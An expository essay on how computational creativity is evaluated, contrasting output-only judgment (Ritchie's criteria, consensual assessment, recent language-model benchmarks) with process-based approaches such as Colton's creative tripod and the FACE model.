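# Judging machine creativity by its process rather than its outputs

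## What it means to judge creativity by product or by process

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to write poems, paint pictures, compose music or propose theorems, and studies whether such programs count as creative. Its researchers have disagreed since the early 2000s about what evidence to use in judging them. Some consider only the product, such as the poem or theorem, while others also consider the process, meaning the steps the program took to produce it.

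In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, the computer scientist Simon Colton (2008) illustrated the difference with an imaginary exhibition called "Dots 2008". An art-lover looks at two paintings and sees only random dots in both. One painter explains that every dot stands for a friend. Its colour records the painter's feeling about that friend, and its position records how close the two of them are. The other painter agrees that the dots are random and describes mixing a random colour and dabbing it on. A week later the art-lover comes back to buy the painting about friendship, but neither painter is there and the art-lover cannot tell which canvas is which. A companion says that either would do because they look alike, but the art-lover buys neither.

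The two paintings are equal as products, so the buyer's preference must come from the process. Colton thinks this preference is perfectly reasonable, since people who look at art often weigh the effort, ingenuity and skill behind a work as well as its appearance. But the buyer knew about the process only because the painters described it. Nothing on the canvas could confirm the story about the friends, and a painter who had invented it would have made the same sale. Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, raises a different doubt, which is that the example may test how appealing a painting is rather than how creative it is. Someone could pay more for the friendship painting because it is touching, without thinking its maker was the more creative of the two. The example therefore makes a good case that process changes what people want,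 but whether process is part of the meaning of "creative" needs further argument.

### Novelty, value and Rhodes's four perspectives

Most researchers start by defining a creative product as one that has both novelty and value, meaning that it is new and that it is good or useful. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call these originality and effectiveness, and describe the definition as widely accepted. Both are required. A meaningless string of letters, an example from Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity*, may be new but is still worthless. A perfect copy of a good sonnet also fails the definition, because it isn't new. Neither requirement concerns how the product was made, so read literally, the definition gives the buyer no reason to prefer one dot painting to the other.

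Value is harder to define than novelty. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) finds two meanings in "new" and three in "surprising", but says that nobody could count the meanings of "valuable". Aesthetic values change over time, differ between groups and are hard to state exactly. Nobody can write a standard of success for paintings into a program, but some practical fields avoid this problem. For example, engineers who want a program to locate leaks in an oil pipeline can write the standard into it.

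Judgments of creativity can also consider the maker and the environment. In 1961 the education scholar Mel Rhodes collected 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination and found four perspectives running through them: person, process, product and press. "Press" is Rhodes's word for the environment, which puts pressure on the maker and later receives the work. At the dots exhibition, the person is the painter, including their temperament and habits. The process is turning friendships into positions and colours, the product is the canvas, and the press includes the gallery, the buyer and the decades of conceptual art that led buyers to care about ideas.

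Jordanous applies the scheme to software and replaces "person" with "producer", because the maker may be a program, a robot, or a group that includes the programmers. The process may then be an algorithm, or an exchange between a program and its users. The press, or environment, includes an audience whose judgment may change when it learns that a computer did the work. Of the 41 papers at the field's main conference in 2015, Jordanous counted 26 that dealt with products, 26 with processes, 21 with the producer and 27 with the environment. Evaluation methods had been narrower until shortly before then, mostly examining a program's products alone or its products and processes together.

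### Boden's distinctions

An idea may be new to the person who has it or new to everyone. Boden calls the first P-creativity, for "psychological", and the second H-creativity, for "historical". Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so the remark is not H-creative, but the girl still had to think of it. Boden adds that she would deserve less credit if an adult had been steering the conversation towards the comparison and had perhaps mentioned one or two of its elements.

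Colton's program HR, which invents mathematical concepts and makes conjectures about them, has produced an example of each kind. HR came up with the refactorable numbers, which are numbers divisible by how many divisors they have. Nine is refactorable, for example, because it has three divisors and is divisible by three. Colton classes that concept as P-creative only. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square, which Colton believed was new to mathematics. The proof is short. The number of divisors must be odd, because it divides an odd number. Divisors come in pairs unless one of them is the number's square root, so a number with an odd count of divisors is a perfect square.

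Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not joined before, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own rules, and finds things there that nobody had noticed. The street artists of Leicester Square do this in a small way with every new caricature. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, for example by dropping one of its constraints. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) illustrates this with benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé opened up aromatic chemistry by suggesting that this one was a ring.

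Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something the old rules did not. Someone has to judge whether the change was deep. Boden's ranking of the three kinds of creativity by difficulty is also out of date. In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest for a machine, because a program could shuffle stored concepts endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world needed to pick out the apt pairings. Language models have since been trained on a large share of everything people have written.

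Boden's distinctions mostly describe how a product relates to the ideas its maker already had, rather than the product itself. The sentence about sleep and knitting is P-creative when the girl comes up with it, but her English teacher would be quoting it. A ring-shaped molecule transforms chemistry only for chemists whose theory had no rings in it. To apply Boden's terms, a judge must therefore know which ideas the maker started with, and the finished product seldom reveals them.

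### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest argument against machine creativity is also about where an idea came from. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Later critics extended this remark about one machine to all computers, arguing that a computer only does what someone tells it to do, so any creativity belongs to the programmer.

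Alan Turing (1950) answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by replying that no one can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us because machines frequently surprised him, usually when he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought this objection rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless. But it is false, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly can still reach results that its programmer never foresaw.

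Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer and brought the machine no credit. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. His answer is fair but does not settle the argument, because surprise is an effect on an audience, and a run of coin tosses can produce it. A critic who cares about origins can accept every surprise Turing reported and still ask who thought of the idea.

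Boden's later answer disputes the word "order". A computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that is very different from doing what the programmer tells it to do. Boden's example is AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over several decades. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes. Although Cohen wrote the rules, it is hard to argue that he chose the colours. Boden also reports that many people would refuse to call a computer "creative" even if its theories were as ground-breaking as Einstein's. Their objection does not depend on what the computer produces, so no product could change their minds.

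### How a language model produces text

Turing also sketched a way to teach a machine without specifying every step. A reward would make the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a punishment would make the behaviour before it unlikely to be repeated. He noted that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey only about as much information as the number given. Developers of language models now use reward on an enormous scale, but they start with text, which carries far more information.

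A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, styles and a good deal about how arguments are structured, and it memorises some passages word for word.

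Training by reward comes afterwards. The model responds to questions and tasks, and each answer receives a score. The score may come from people comparing answers, from another model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check such as running code. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody needs to show the model a correct answer at this stage, because it improves by trying things, some of which earn a reward.

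The model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the network gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing that token is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Users or developers set the number *T*, called the "temperature", and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. After the opening words of Macbeth's line about sleep, almost all the probability falls on Shakespeare's next word, but after "Sleep is like" it spreads over many continuations, so two runs will probably differ. Many current models use the same method to write a reasoning trace, the working that precedes the answer.

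Lovelace's objection fits such a system awkwardly, because no programmer wrote the rules by which it picks a word, so it isn't carrying out orders in the sense she had in mind. But a critic can instead credit the millions of people who wrote the training text. A model trained on *Macbeth* is in the English teacher's position, not the girl's, but for most of what a model writes, nobody can say offhand which of the two it resembles.

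### Four positions

Researchers and philosophers hold four main views about what should count when judging creativity. Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist, proposed judging a program by its output alone, which would rate the dot paintings equally. Colton also wants to consider the program's behaviour, and looks for skill, appreciation and imagination in it.

The philosophers Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that something is creative only if the right sort of process produced it. Many who agree think this process must involve intention, meaning that the maker made the thing on purpose. This requirement does not neatly separate the two painters, since the one who dabbed at random also meant to dab at random.

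A fourth view finds creativity in generating many candidates, testing them and keeping what works. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed an early form of it in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". According to Xie's (2025) summary of the theory in *Human Creativity and AI*, new ideas arise unpredictably, much as mutations do, and the environment retains the ones that prove effective. On this view, the second painter's process falls short because he stopped after one canvas, not because it was random. It would be much more creative if he had painted a hundred canvases, studied each and thrown away ninety-nine.

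The four views disagree about whether anyone can observe a process well enough to judge it, since the buyer at the exhibition had only the painters' word for how they worked. Those who want to judge the process disagree about what it must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some possible requirements: that the process proceed without rules, that it be conscious, and that it express the maker's own agency. With language models, it is also hard to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of the training text. All four views have to account for AI systems that now do research, where a proof checker can certify that a theorem is correct but cannot determine whether the idea behind it was new.

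## The case for looking only at the output

People regularly call a novel or a painting creative while knowing almost nothing about how it was made. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, based the case for output-only judgment on this habit. A judge of human work can study a poem, compare it with other poems and perhaps learn which ones the poet had read, but can't observe the thoughts that produced it. Because the word "creative" comes from such judgments about people, Ritchie wanted any definition for programs to stay close to ordinary usage and to rely only on evidence that a judge could also have about a person. This rules out considering the program's inner workings, a restriction that Ritchie admitted was contentious and possibly too simple.

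In an earlier paper, *Assessing Creativity* (2001), Ritchie complained that Boden held machines to a stricter standard than people. Early Cubist paintings count as transforming art because the paintings themselves broke with earlier pictures and set new norms for later ones. On Boden's account, a program must both produce something comparable and contain an explicit step that transforms its conceptual space. The extra test seems to exist only because researchers can read a program's code but not a painter's mind.

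Defining creativity by a mechanism also prevents researchers from testing whether that mechanism produces creativity. If a researcher who believes that creativity comes from analogy defines a creative program as one that reasons by analogy, analogy programs will count as more creative than evolutionary ones whatever poems the two kinds write. Ritchie wanted the question of which mechanisms produce creativity to stay open, so researchers need a way to recognise creative results without assuming how they are produced. Evidence from process and output can also conflict, as when a program transforms its conceptual space but prints dull verse. Colton had suggested privately that a program deserves more credit if it reaches equally good results by simpler means. Ritchie asked how to weigh simplicity against the quality of the poems, or whether simplicity should only break ties.

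Under this view, a judge can still give credit for a method. When the judge happens to know the method, Ritchie treats it as an abstract product and compares it with other methods. For example, if an artist invents an original way of making a sculpture and hires technicians to carry it out, the artist gets credit for the method, though some features of the sculpture may owe more to the technicians. A judge can assess an algorithm in the same way, but the credit normally belongs to whoever devised it. Treating methods as products therefore explains why people admire an ingenious program, but it doesn't show that the program was creative.

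### Ritchie's formal scheme

Ritchie starts from everything a program could output, such as all possible strings of words, and gives each item *x* two ratings between 0 and 1. The typicality rating typ(*x*) measures how recognisable *x* is as an example of its kind, and the value rating val(*x*) measures how good it is. Both normally come from human judges. For example, in a test of the joke generator JAPE, judges decided whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. The poetry programs of 2007 often printed things that readers didn't recognise as poems, so typicality had to be rated rather than assumed, as it can be for a published poet's work.

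The scheme also has an inspiring set *I*, the existing examples that guided the program's construction or operation, and a result set *R*, the items the program produced. It has no separate rating for novelty. An item can be new because it is untypical of its kind or because it is not in *I*.

Four thresholds turn the ratings into verdicts. An item is typical if its typicality is at least α, untypical if its typicality is at most β, and good if its value is at least γ. The program meets a criterion if its score on that criterion exceeds θ. Ritchie's 18 criteria fall into these groups, where "a" marks a corrected formula:

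| Group | Criteria on all results | Criteria on results outside *I* |
|---|---|---|
| Basic success: are these poems at all? | 1, 2, 9 | 11, 13, 15 |
| Quality, whether typical or not | 3, 4 | 12, 14, 16 |
| Conventional skill: good and typical | 5 | 17 |
| Unconventional skill: good and untypical | 6, 7, 8a | 18 |
| Avoiding replication | 10a | |

Within a group, some criteria are averages and others are proportions. For example, criterion 1 is the average typicality of the results, and criterion 2 is the share that are typical. Criterion 9 is the share of the inspiring set that the program reproduces. Ritchie defends this criterion, which seems to reward copying, by arguing that rediscovering known mathematical concepts would at least show that computation can reach them.

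A program can't score highly on all the criteria, because some favour typical results and others favour untypical ones. Ritchie meant evaluators to choose from the list, and objected when later researchers used the first 14 criteria as a checklist.

Most of the argument about novelty depends on four of the formulas. In them, |*X*| is the number of items in *X*, *I* ∩ *R* is the set of results already in the inspiring set, and *R* − *I* is the set of new results.

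- Criterion 10a: 1 − |*I* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|
- Criterion 14: |good items in *R* − *I*| / |*R*|
- Criterion 16: |good items in *R* − *I*| / |*R* − *I*|
- Criterion 18: |good and untypical items in *R* − *I*| / |*R* − *I*|

Suppose a program writes ten poems, four of which are already in *I*. Judges give the six new ones values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With γ at 0.7, three of the six are good. Criterion 10a gives 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, criterion 14 gives 3/10 = 0.3, and criterion 16 gives 3/6 = 0.5. If only one of the three good poems is untypical, criterion 18 gives 1/6, or about 0.17. Criteria 14 and 16 count the same three poems, but the four copies lower only the score on 14.

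Moving γ changes the result without changing a word of the poems:

| γ | Good new poems | Criterion 14 | Criterion 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

If θ is 0.45, the program fails criterion 16 in the top row and passes in the other two. If θ is 0.5, it also fails in the middle row, because the score must exceed the threshold.

The choice of threshold made a large difference for WASP, Pablo Gervás's Spanish poetry program, which took a single sixteenth-century sonnet as its inspiring set. Volunteers rated 168 of its stanzas. By Ritchie's account, 24 per cent of them were good with the threshold γ at 0.7, and 68 per cent were good with γ at 0.3. Ritchie suggests deriving the thresholds from ratings of human work. Two researchers testing a melody generator did so, using the average rating of human-composed melodies, 3.87 out of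 5, as one of their thresholds. Eight of the program's 21 melodies passed it. This threshold still depends on which human melodies are chosen, but it is much less arbitrary than a round number.

### Judging by expert consensus

Ritchie says little about who should supply the ratings, a problem psychologists had been working on for decades. Teresa Amabile wanted to know how rewards, surveillance and other social pressures affect creativity. The creativity tests of the 1970s were little help because they were designed to bring out lasting differences between people. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, describe the alternative Amabile published in 1982, the consensual assessment technique, which scores the work instead of the person. A product counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges, working independently, agree that it is. Hennessey,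 Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, stress that this definition concerns the product and not the process.

In a typical experiment, participants get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about 15 minutes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly". Ten or so judges, often artists or art students, rate the collages for creativity. They work alone, see the collages in different random orders, and compare them with one another, because almost any of them would look poor beside a masterpiece. The researcher gives the judges no training and no definition of creativity. For new kinds of task, the judges also rate technical quality, so that the researcher can check whether by "creative" they just mean "well made".

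If the ratings of *n* judges have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the panel's reliability is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or more. Ten judges reach 0.71 with an average correlation of 0.2, so a panel can be reliable even if its judges agree rather weakly. Cseh and Jeffries report in *A scattered CAT* that researchers regard the consensual assessment technique as a gold standard, although choices of procedure affect its reliability.

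The choice of judges strongly affects which works are rated creative. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 10 published poets and 106 students rated about 200 short science-fiction poems. The poets' reliability was 0.80, while the students' was 0.58 after adjustment to a panel of ten. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.22.

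Information about the maker also influences judges. In a 1994 experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group learned the makers' real ages, another got false ages with children and adults swapped, and a third got no ages. Both groups that got ages gave higher creativity ratings than the group that didn't. This is a good reason to hide the maker's identity when comparing people with programs.

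Consensus also changes over time. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) gives the example of van Gogh, whose contemporaries ignored work that later generations prized. If creativity depends on the panel's view of value, van Gogh became more creative after he died. The psychologist Robert Weisberg would drop value from the definition for this reason. Lamb and colleagues keep it for most purposes, because people judge human art and science by their value and should hold programs to the same standard.

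### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers now score language models in much the same way, often with another language model as the judge. Many rate usefulness, originality and surprise, criteria the psychologist Dean Simonton adapted from the US patent office's requirement that an invention be new, useful and non-obvious.

*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind called C2-Eval. Some of its tasks, such as trivia and programming, have answers that software can check. For these, usefulness is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Originality is the number of distinct correct answers, counting near-duplicates as one. Surprise is 1 minus the model's average stated confidence in its correct answers. For stories and practical ideas, a judge model scores each quality from 0 to 5. The benchmark converts all scores to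 a 100-point scale and averages the three qualities.

On text tasks, Qwen3-235B scored highest at 58.3, followed by o4-mini at 57.7. Size alone made little difference among older models, since Qwen2.5 scored 35.3 with 72 billion parameters and 35.4 with 32 billion. Reasoning seemed to help much more. QwQ-32B, which writes a reasoning trace before answering, scored 54.3.

Two design choices weaken these numbers as measures of creativity. First, the surprise score depends on stated confidence, which is not a property of the product. If two models print the same correct program, the one that reports less confidence will score higher for surprise. Second, averaging lets accuracy make up for missing novelty. On trivia, o4-mini scored 86.6 for usefulness, 8.1 for originality and 17.1 for surprise, so most of its creativity score of 37.3 came from answering correctly. Ritchie's criterion 18, by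 contrast, credits a result only if it is both new and good.

The judge models are a further problem. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a judge model rated them without being told who wrote which. The readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge model gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Its surprise ratings for the human stories were almost unrelated to the readers' ratings (a correlation of 0.01). Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge model, and others may do better. But C2-Eval's story prompts come from the same collection, and its story scores can't be taken as a measure of readers'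 opinions until someone checks its judge in the same way.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) ask language models to describe a creature from another planet. Three judge models then check ten features of the creature, such as how it moves and senses, for departures from Earth animals. Having six legs doesn't count as a departure, because the creature still walks, but rolling does. With a plain prompt, the averages for ten models ranged from 2.16 to 6.88 departures, while 100 human participants averaged 1.93. When the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth life as possible, every model averaged at least 8.68.

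The judges agreed closely, and the task gives "new" a clear meaning. The comparison with people is less convincing, because the participants were paid crowd workers who typically spent about 11 minutes on the study, and because any feature a description leaves out counts as Earth-like, so longer descriptions tend to score higher. The jump to 8.68 suggests that the plain prompt measures what a model usually does more than what it can do. AlienBench also doesn't score value.

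Other researchers measure novelty without any outside reference. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses semantic entropy, roughly how much a model's answers to one prompt vary in meaning. This helps detect a model that keeps telling the same story, but a model could score high by reciting many different stories from memory.

### Fairness and its limits

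Judging only the output is fair in that people and programs face the same test. Ritchie noted that some critics refuse to call a program creative once they see how mundane its workings are. Blind rating keeps that reaction out of the score, as it did when Tutone's readers rated the human and AI stories about equally. Judging only the output also keeps researchers from crediting an elaborate process that never produces anything good.

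The claim that people are judged only by what they make is weaker. Readers who discover that a poet copied a poem withdraw their admiration, although the poem hasn't changed. Ritchie also lists working unaided as a minor test of human creativity. Judges often ignore how a person worked because they can't find out, which doesn't show that the process is irrelevant. They can often learn how a program produced its output.

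The argument about circularity is stronger, but it only rules out definitions that assume a disputed mechanism. A rule that copying earns no credit is compatible with either analogy or evolution as the mechanism. Ritchie's scheme contains a version of that rule, since ten of its 18 criteria use the inspiring set, which nobody can identify by reading the poems. The scheme therefore already depends on some facts about how the program produced its results.

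If those facts are incomplete, the evaluator can mistake a copy for an invention. Suppose two of the three good new poems in the worked example came from an obscure magazine the evaluator had left out of *I*. The correct score would then be 0.4 instead of 0.6 on criterion 10a, 0.1 instead of 0.3 on criterion 14, and 0.25 instead of 0.5 on criterion 16. Even with a complete list, the formulas would count a copied poem with one word changed as new, because they recognise only exact matches. Ritchie acknowledged this and suggested counting anything within a chosen distance of *I* as a copy, which adds another threshold.

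For a language model, the inspiring set is roughly its training data, which outsiders can rarely search in full. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen concede that their score can't separate a memorised creature from a newly imagined one. Judges in *Caesar* (2026), which tests AI agents on creative questions, are told to make this kind of distinction, giving 9 or 10 out of 10 for "genuine invention" and 5 or 6 for a "clever remix". A judge who has never seen the source of a remix can't apply that scale correctly. Comparing a model's text with its training data can catch some copies, but it requires looking at more than the output.

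Lucky accidents are hard to detect for a different reason. Ritchie admits that the scheme can't distinguish random generation from any other method. Scoring by proportions gives some protection because a program that shuffles words will print mostly nonsense, and one good line in a million will barely change its scores. That protection disappears if someone picks out the best results and presents them as the whole of *R*. Dan Ventura's deliberately simple picture program RASTER exposes a similar weakness. Even without selection, evaluators can read too much into one success. The melody generator's evaluators concluded that it could produce creative melodies because one of its 21 was both untypical and good.

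A program can also get credit for its programmer's ideas. Suppose a programmer thinks of a striking metaphor and writes it into the code. The inspiring set contains only existing poems, so the first poem with the metaphor counts as new. Ritchie left the designer's contribution largely unexplored but discussed a proposal by the computer scientist John Koza and colleagues to compare what a method adds with what its human designers put in. By that measure, they rated the chess program Deep Blue poorly, despite its success, because people had built so much chess knowledge into it. Colton, Alison Pease and Ritchie suggested removing parts of a program's input knowledge to see which good results disappear, but this requires access to the program.

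## The case for looking at how the program behaves

While developing HR, Colton judged each version only by whether it produced better or more varied mathematics. That view changed because of how people reacted to Colton's next program, The Painting Fool, which makes pictures by simulating paints, pencils and pastels. People who watched it add one stroke at a time seemed to value the pictures more than if an image filter had produced them instantly. The evidence was anecdotal, but it fits how people treat human art. For example, almost everyone who admires Marcel Duchamp's urinal admires his decision to present it as art rather than its shape.

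Colton thought this interest in process traps software in a vicious circle. Most people start out believing that machines can't create. In 1934 an article in *Meccano Magazine* about equation-solving machines already declared that creative thinking would always be beyond them. Someone who believes this sees no creativity behind a program's picture and so rates it lower. The low rating then suggests that the program makes poor pictures, which confirms the belief. Improving the pictures helps only so much, because the belief lowers the ratings of the better ones too.

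Hiding the maker's identity would also remove the circularity, and it suits Ritchie's approach. Colton objects that galleries tell buyers who made each work, so the useful test is which picture people would buy when they know its origin. His objection matters to anyone who wants computer art to compete with human art, but blind rating is simpler and still works for a researcher who only wants to keep prejudice out of the scores. Colton's other reason for looking past the output is harder to answer. Painters change their standards over a career and often rebel against shared ideas of beauty, so a judge who fixes the measure of quality in advance can't credit a program for developing its own.

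The argument applies better to some fields than others. In a position statement, Colton accepts that people can enjoy a joke without knowing how it was produced, and that scientists can often measure the worth of a hypothesis the same way. But these are judgments of value, and a theorem's value doesn't show whether the program or its programmer deserves credit for it.

### The creative tripod

Colton proposed looking for skill, appreciation and imagination in a program's behaviour. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would produce only pastiches. Colton called the scheme the creative tripod because all three qualities are needed, just as a tripod needs all three legs.

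The programmer, the program and the audience can each supply some of the skill, appreciation or imagination involved. In many evolutionary art programs, for example, the software breeds new images from old ones and a person picks the best, so the person supplies the appreciation. Under Colton's rule, people should consider software creative if they perceive all three behaviours in the software itself, however much the programmer or audience also contributed, but not if any of the three is missing.

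Colton applied the rule to several programs:

| Program | Skill | Appreciation | Imagination | Verdict in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARON | Paints its scenes | None | Invents the scenes | Not creative |
| HR | Forms concepts, makes conjectures and proves some of them | Scores how interesting each concept is | Makes unexpected discoveries from very little input | Creative |
| John Collomosse's cubist program | Simulates brushstrokes | Finds the important parts of a photograph | Rebuilds the photograph as a cubist picture | Creative |
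| The Painting Fool | Simulates many media and styles | Matches its style to a sitter's emotion | Invents skylines and flower arrangements | Not yet creative |

AARON failed because it could not judge the value of its own pictures. Harold Cohen looked through them each morning and decided which to keep. HR, by contrast, uses its scores to pick the most interesting concept so far in each round, then builds new ones from it. Colton cited as evidence of imagination that HR could start with only the ability to multiply two numbers and, ten minutes later, produce the conjecture about odd refactorable numbers. If a child did that, people would call the child imaginative, or at least inventive.

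Colton developed The Painting Fool's skilful, appreciative and imaginative behaviours one at a time. Its first gallery, of buildings and cityscapes, extended its skills. For the second, 222 portraits of the actress Audrey Tautou, Colton added about fifty styles and tagged each with an emotion, so that "happy" produced vivid colours and slapdash acrylics. A separate vision program could then recognise a sitter's expression and send The Painting Fool the matching keyword. Later, The Painting Fool began inventing scenes, sometimes working towards goals that another program, HR, had devised for it. Colton still didn't call it creative, because it never showed all three behaviours at the same time.

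These verdicts use "appreciation" in two senses. AARON failed because it couldn't evaluate its own pictures, but the cubist program passed because it could find the important regions of someone else's photograph. AARON's knowledge of how people and plants fit into a room might be enough to meet the standard Colton set for the cubist program, and the cubist program would probably fail the standard applied to AARON. HR's case is also less clear than it looks in the table, because a user sets the weight of each measure of interestingness.

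### FACE: listing what a program creates

Three years later Colton helped develop a more formal scheme. Colton, Charnley and Pease, in *Computational Creativity Theory*, list the types of thing a program can produce and record which of them it did produce. They call the production of one such thing a generative act. The name FACE comes from the four types:

- A **concept** (C) is a program, or something that works like one, which takes an input and gives an output.
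- An **expression** (E) is an example of the concept, meaning one input together with its output.
- An **aesthetic measure** (A) is a function that gives a concept and its expression a score of zero or more.
- **Framing information** (F) is text, in language people can understand, about one or more of the acts. It may explain how the program worked, place the result in a cultural or historical context, or report how it scored. It may even obscure the process, so that the audience has more to interpret.

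Each type has two levels, which makes eight generative acts. A ground-level act, marked *g*, produces the thing itself, and a process-level act, marked *p*, produces a method for making such things. Pease and Colton, in *Computational Creativity Theory*, a companion paper with the same main title, illustrate all eight with the prime numbers:

| Type | Ground level | Process level |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Eᵍ: a number, marked as prime or not | Eᵖ: a procedure for testing numbers, such as the Sieve of Eratosthenes |
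| Concept | Cᵍ: the idea of a prime number | Cᵖ: a way of finding new concepts in number theory |
| Aesthetic | Aᵍ: a judgment of how valuable the idea of primes is | Aᵖ: a way of judging such concepts, for instance by how many fields use them |
| Framing | Fᵍ: theorems that connect primes to the rest of number theory | Fᵖ: a way of finding such theorems |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. Pease and Colton treat theorems about primes as framing, but Colton and colleagues classify the proof of a theorem as a concept because a proof checker can run it like a program.

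A creative act is a tuple, a list with at least one generative act and no more than one of each type. AARON invents a scene and paints it, so its tuple is ⟨Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. HR invents concepts and finds examples of them, using measures of interest that a user supplied, so its tuple is ⟨Āᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. The bar marks an act that someone other than the software performed. The scheme sets no minimum for importance, so even multiplying two numbers counts as ⟨Eᵍ⟩.

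Colton and colleagues suggest five ways to compare programs:

- Count how many creative acts each one performs.
- Rank an act higher if it includes more types of generative act, so that ⟨Aᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩ beats ⟨Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. They call this the cumulative way.
- Agree that some types are worth more than others, for example Cᵖ > Aᵍ > Cᵍ > Eᵍ.
- Compare the methods behind the acts, for example by ranking random generation below learning from examples.
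- Score the results with an aesthetic measure and compare the average, the best, the worst, or the share above a threshold.

Colton and colleagues compared HR with AM, an earlier mathematical program by Douglas Lenat, and the result depended on the measure. The two are equal on the cumulative measure, since both invent concepts and find examples. HR ranks higher on method because it also proves and disproves conjectures, and AM ranks higher on quality because a larger share of its concepts were interesting. But the tuples alone don't show that AM contained more rules for producing concepts than it produced concepts in any session, while HR produced thousands of concepts from a handful of rules. AM's large number of rules suggests that Lenat had tuned it to reach particular results.

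Lamb and colleagues call all these rankings vague, and say that comparing methods is close to tautology, because a program counts as more creative if its process is more creative. They also report that when Jordanous applied FACE to programs that improvise music, it ranked them in the opposite order to other evaluation methods. This is a poor result for a scheme meant to measure progress, though it doesn't prove FACE wrong, since the other methods could share a fault.

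### A poetry program and a language-model agent as tuples

*Full-FACE Poetry Generation* (Colton, Goodwin and Veale, 2012) describes a program that performs all four ground-level acts, apparently the first poetry program to do so. The program scores the emotional tone of the past day's *Guardian* articles and uses the result to set its mood to good or bad. It picks an article to match the mood, extracts key phrases, and combines them with similes from a collection of about 22,000. It also designs a template for the poem and chooses one or two of four standards for ranking the results: fit with the mood, unusual vocabulary, patterns of sound, and relevance to the article. It then writes 1,000 poems, keeps the one that ranks highest, and adds a commentary.

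The template is the concept, the poem is the expression, the chosen standards are the aesthetic and the commentary is the framing, which gives ⟨Fᵍ, Aᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. This puts the program above both AARON and HR on the cumulative ranking.

That rank looks generous given what fills the slots. The programmers wrote all four standards, and the program often chose among them at random. The 1,000 poems also got such similar scores that the choice of standard affected the result less than Colton and colleagues had hoped. One poem, based on a report of a racist attack, came with the remark "I like how words like attack and snake sound together." The program counts the two words as a rhyme because they end in the same consonant, and the programmers wrote the commentary's sentence patterns. A fuller description, ⟨F̄ᵖ, Fᵍ, Āᵖ, Aᵍ, C̄ᵖ, Cᵍ, Ēᵖ, Eᵍ⟩, would use bars to mark what the programmers contributed,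 which includes every method.

The notation can also describe a current language-model agent, in which a model plans steps, runs tools and reads the results. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a faster way to sort delivery addresses. The agent writes a sorting routine (the concept), runs it on a list (the expression) and explains its design (the framing). The tuple is ⟨Fᵍ, Āᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩, with a bar over the A because the engineer chose speed as the standard. If the engineer had asked only for a "better" routine, and the agent had decided to balance speed against memory use, the A would have no bar. If the agent had first written a script to generate candidate routines, the tuple would also include a Cᵖ.

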